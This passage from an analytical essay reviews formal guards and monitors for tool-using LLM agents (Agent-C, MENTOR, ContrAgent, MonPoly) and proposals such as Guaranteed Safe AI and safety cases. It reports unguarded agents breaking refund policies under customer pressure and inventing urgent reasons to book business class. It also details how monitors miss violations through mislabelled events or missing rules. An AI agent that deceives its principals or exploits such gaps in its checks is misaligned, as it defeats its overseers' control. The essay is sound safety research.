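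| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% scores follow from the proof if the scoring applies the same rules, so they only confirm that the software works as designed. The utility scores are more informative, though their definition favours Agent-C by counting only tasks completed without breaking a rule. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of retail tasks, so its utility could not have exceeded 38%. Agent-C scored 53%, so some tasks in which the model would otherwise have broken a rule must have ended in a permitted success.

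AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules that developers write by hand, did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. Kamath's team wrote the AgentSpec rules. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the team compared Agent-C only with unguarded agents, arguing that the other guards can't guarantee conformance. That is true, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse those guards would have been, so the evidence that Agent-C beats other guards comes from three Qwen3 models.

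The case for enforcement is stronger where a customer pushes for something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard broke a rule in 13 and did the intended harm in five. With Agent-C, the agent did no harm in any of the 17. In one task, the customer wanted a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. The unguarded model tried to send it there, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 for the unguarded agent.

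### Rules from manuals and contracts

Companies usually have manuals rather than formulas, so *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate one into the other. One model turns the manual into temporal logic and argument constraints. Another generates test sequences and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program then reports where the formulas and labels disagree, and a third model settles the disagreements. The process repeats until none remain or it reaches a limit on rounds.

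Their running example is a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat left. The distance rule becomes

$$\neg(\text{train} \vee \text{flight}) \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{distance}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means "unless and until": no booking may happen before a distance check. Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class, or never booked anything. MENTOR blocks forbidden calls, suggests a permitted one, and reminds the agent of duties it hasn't yet fulfilled.

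Anand and colleagues count a task as a success only if all five runs of it succeed. On retail tasks, MENTOR's text feedback raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 21% to 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 23% to 26%. On a set of bank tasks, it raised the much weaker Llama 3.1's from 0% to 76%. These gains are useful, but both models tested on retail tasks still failed at least one run on more than half of them, so they aren't reliable. MENTOR also depends on language models translating correctly.

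In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write the rules as assume-guarantee contracts. For example, a contract can state that if a policy service supplies valid authorisations (the assumption), the agent refunds only what the service authorised (the guarantee). A language model drafts the contracts, people review them, and the paper's system, ContrAgent, compiles them into finite automata that track the session. If a contract caps refunds at $42 and the agent proposes $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves.

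They tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven fields, with 40 tasks in each and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge is nearly as safe as a locked door and about as helpful. ContrAgent gets the same safety at almost no cost in completed tasks, and adds about a tenth of a second per task. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, because its verdict doesn't depend on the agent's model. (Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.)

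In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recordings of earlier agent runs, without blocking any actions. They used MonPoly, a general-purpose monitor for temporal logic, with five generic rules, such as one requiring approval before a destructive action. In recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70% of the runs in which an attacker had succeeded, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). Blocking that many harmless runs would be impractical, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the generic rules to select cases for human review.

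### Do these tools look ahead?

The lookup rule concerns only the past, so a tool can enforce it without looking ahead. Enforcing a rule about the future requires looking ahead, as a shield does.

Agent-C looks further than the next step, but it assumes that other programs will reply favorably. Suppose a company requires its agent to close every order it opens before the session ends, and forbids closing an order while the payment is pending. When the agent proposes to open an order, Agent-C's solver searches for any continuation that satisfies both rules, and it can choose the other programs' replies. It finds a continuation in which the payment clears, so Agent-C allows the call. A worst-case shield would block the call, because the bank might leave the payment pending until the session ends.

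ContrAgent makes the same assumption and checks each contract separately. For example, one contract might forbid anyone to change a file after an audit, while another requires the agent to correct the file after logging a complaint. After an audit, logging a complaint makes it impossible to satisfy both. But each contract can still be satisfied on its own, so ContrAgent would allow the complaint. Agent-C, which gives all the rules to the solver together, would block it. ContrAgent does test its library for conflicts in advance, but these two contracts would pass because they are compatible in any session without an audit.

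MENTOR comes closest to a shield. It turns the temporal rules into a safety game, extended with duties the agent must fulfil, and uses it to work out which tools are unsafe at each point. However, no strategy can force an airline to accept a booking. MENTOR prevents the agent from stopping while the booking is outstanding, but only up to a preset number of calls. The game covers only the choice of tool, and a solver checks the arguments separately when the agent proposes a call.

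| | Source of the rules | How text becomes events | Looks ahead | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | developers | the agent's calls and a database | to some continuation that satisfies all rules | GPT-5, retail: 71% to 74% |
| Anand and colleagues | language models, from a manual | a language model labels text | in a game against the environment | GPT-5.4 mini, retail, five runs out of five: 21% to 40% |
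| Xiao and colleagues | a language model drafts, people review | pattern matching and counters | to some continuation for each contract | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 91% to 90% |
| Kekatos and colleagues | researchers, five generic rules | keywords in tool names | no | not measured; alarms in 29% of harmless runs |

The last column doesn't rank the systems, because the tasks and the definitions of success differ.

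### Two translations without a proof

For these systems, someone can prove only that the recorded sequence obeys the formal rule. A company also needs the rule to capture what the company wants and the record to be accurate.

The shop's lookup rule illustrates the first gap. It is presumably meant to keep strangers from reading other people's orders, but a stranger who knows Sofia Li's email address satisfies it, so the agent can disclose her order without invalidating the proof. The formula that Kamath and colleagues print is also narrower than the policy, because it accepts lookup by email but not by name and postcode. Their full set of rules may cover both. If it didn't, Agent-C would always turn away honest customers who gave their name and postcode.

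Often the right rule is missing. ContrAgent's contracts caught 75% of 5,435 recorded runs that broke a procedure, and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test. Xiao and colleagues checked whether misread events explained the misses, but correcting the most important one raised the overall figure by just 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that no contract covered.

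A rule can also be faithful to a company's written policy but matter little to the company. Another benchmark's policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in nearly all the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, so under the contracts it completed no task reliably. When Xiao and colleagues left this rule out, its reliable completion rate rose to between 19% and 59%, depending on the field. Whether the agent's performance is acceptable depends on how much the company cares about this rule, which no verifier can determine.

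The second gap is between text and events. Some rules require the customer's consent, but a "yes" in a chat isn't a tool call, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it misunderstands the customer, it records an approval that nobody gave, and the solver accepts it. MENTOR uses a language model to label the request and the replies from tools. If that model labels an ordinary trip "urgent", the rules permit business class. Anand and colleagues found that small commercial models label well enough, while open models had difficulty until they were fine-tuned.

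Kekatos and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the logic itself contributes little to the errors. On one collection of recordings, MonPoly, an independent monitor, and a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof all flagged the same 347 of 483 runs. The errors came from the events supplied to the monitors. The keyword matcher at first mistook unrelated Slack tools for approvals because the tools' names contained "ack". In the recordings with the many false alarms, the user speaks only once, at the start, and so can never approve anything the agent proposes. A rule against deleting without approval therefore prohibits every deletion in those recordings. In τ-bench, where customers keep talking, 52.5% of recorded sessions contain an approval before the agent changes anything.

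A more specific rule, which flagged only transfers to payees absent from the customer's account data, also reduced alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A shop's refund agent works with a few dozen tools and one database. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, with Seshia as a co-author) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI in general, including far more capable systems. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability rather than absolute.

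These are the $E$, the $\Phi$ and the decision procedure of verified AI. The difference is what $E$ must contain. Suppose an AI system designs DNA sequences and orders them from a laboratory, and $\Phi$ forbids it to create a dangerous pathogen. $E$ must then predict what an organism with a given sequence would do inside a human body.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a world model needn't be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. This is right for the shop, where nobody has to model the customer's psychology to enforce the lookup rule. It helps much less with the DNA designer. Letting it order only sequences from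 a list of known harmless ones requires hardly any biology but prevents it from designing anything new, and a more permissive rule needs a model that biologists don't have.

Other harms are hard to specify even when the facts are clear. R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, includes privacy leaks, misinformation and bad advice. Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules caught 24% of the unsafe records, because most of the harm was in what the agent wrote. Xiao and colleagues caught 87% with contracts derived from the collection's own list of risks, so careful rules can catch more than generic ones. But we lack such a list for a general-purpose system in a new situation, and Xiao and colleagues say the records they missed depended on meaning, which a check on tool calls can't judge.

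A defender of Guaranteed Safe AI can accept all this and still want proofs for the harms that do have definitions. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody calls the result a safe AI system, because the proofs establish only certain limits and don't cover what the system does within them.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed based on these ideas. Its central component, a "gatekeeper", checks another AI system's actions against a mathematical model, much like a shield.

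### When machines write the proofs

Proof has also taken a great deal of work. The verified kernel seL4 required over 20 person-years of proof effort and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof, according to *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). Few companies would pay for that. Barrett also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. He and his *CSLib* colleagues hope that AI systems will do much of this work in future.

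Unlike most other AI output, AI-written proofs don't require readers to trust the author. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If a language model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the kernel rejects the proof.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that this allowed him to direct a group of AI agents that wrote a compiler, a small operating layer and a processor design, along with proofs in Lean. The work took five weeks, mostly evenings and weekends, and he then submitted the chip for manufacture. He read none of the proofs. The agents and the kernel caught more than 200 errors in the mathematical part of the project, and according to Hickey no incorrect proof entered the record.

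This case is self-reported, by a specialist who once built a proof system. The systems part comes to about 22,000 lines of Lean, a small fraction of seL4's total. The proofs also cover only part of the chip. In the version Hickey measured, 288 of its 902 one-bit memory elements came from designs that the Lean kernel had checked, and AI agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. Even so, if one person can produce proofs at this rate with ordinary subscriptions, the cost objection to verifying software and circuits with exactly defined behaviour is much weaker than it was.

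It is not much weaker for neural networks. The worst-case difficulty of verifying them doesn't depend on who writes the proof. And if a network violates a property, no one can prove that the property holds.

A better prover doesn't supply the specification either. CSLib, a planned library of verified computer science in Lean, includes a sorting algorithm with a theorem stating that the output is in order and contains exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the theorem. Another theorem limits the number of comparisons, which are counted from marks the programmer places in the code by hand. Barrett and colleagues warn that a user could place the marks wrongly. Lean's kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be about the wrong number.

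The kernel can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted. Only people know what they wanted, and often only vaguely until they see a bad result. Hickey therefore leaves two tasks to the human: stating the goal and reading what the agents proved. To make the reading easier, his agents restate each theorem in simpler terms, and the kernel checks that the original implies the restatement, so the restatement may be weaker than the theorem but never stronger.

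AI can help draft specifications. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into rules, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility on the retail tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones. But the shop already had a policy in clear English. Nobody has an equivalent document for "do no serious harm", and a model that drafted one would be setting the rules meant to constrain it.

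### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it.

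None of these arguments is a proof that $S \parallel E \models \Phi$. A developer who argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability has usually searched for that ability and not found it, which is an attempt at falsification. An argument from trustworthiness requires evidence about how the model will behave in untested situations. The argument from control leaves the most room for formal methods, because a control can be a small program with a precise task.

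For the refund agent, a safety case could use Agent-C's theorem to support one claim, that no order opens before a matching lookup. It would need other evidence that the database is correct, that nothing bypasses the check, and that knowing an email address is sufficient proof of identity. A reviewer should probably spend most of her time on the last of these.
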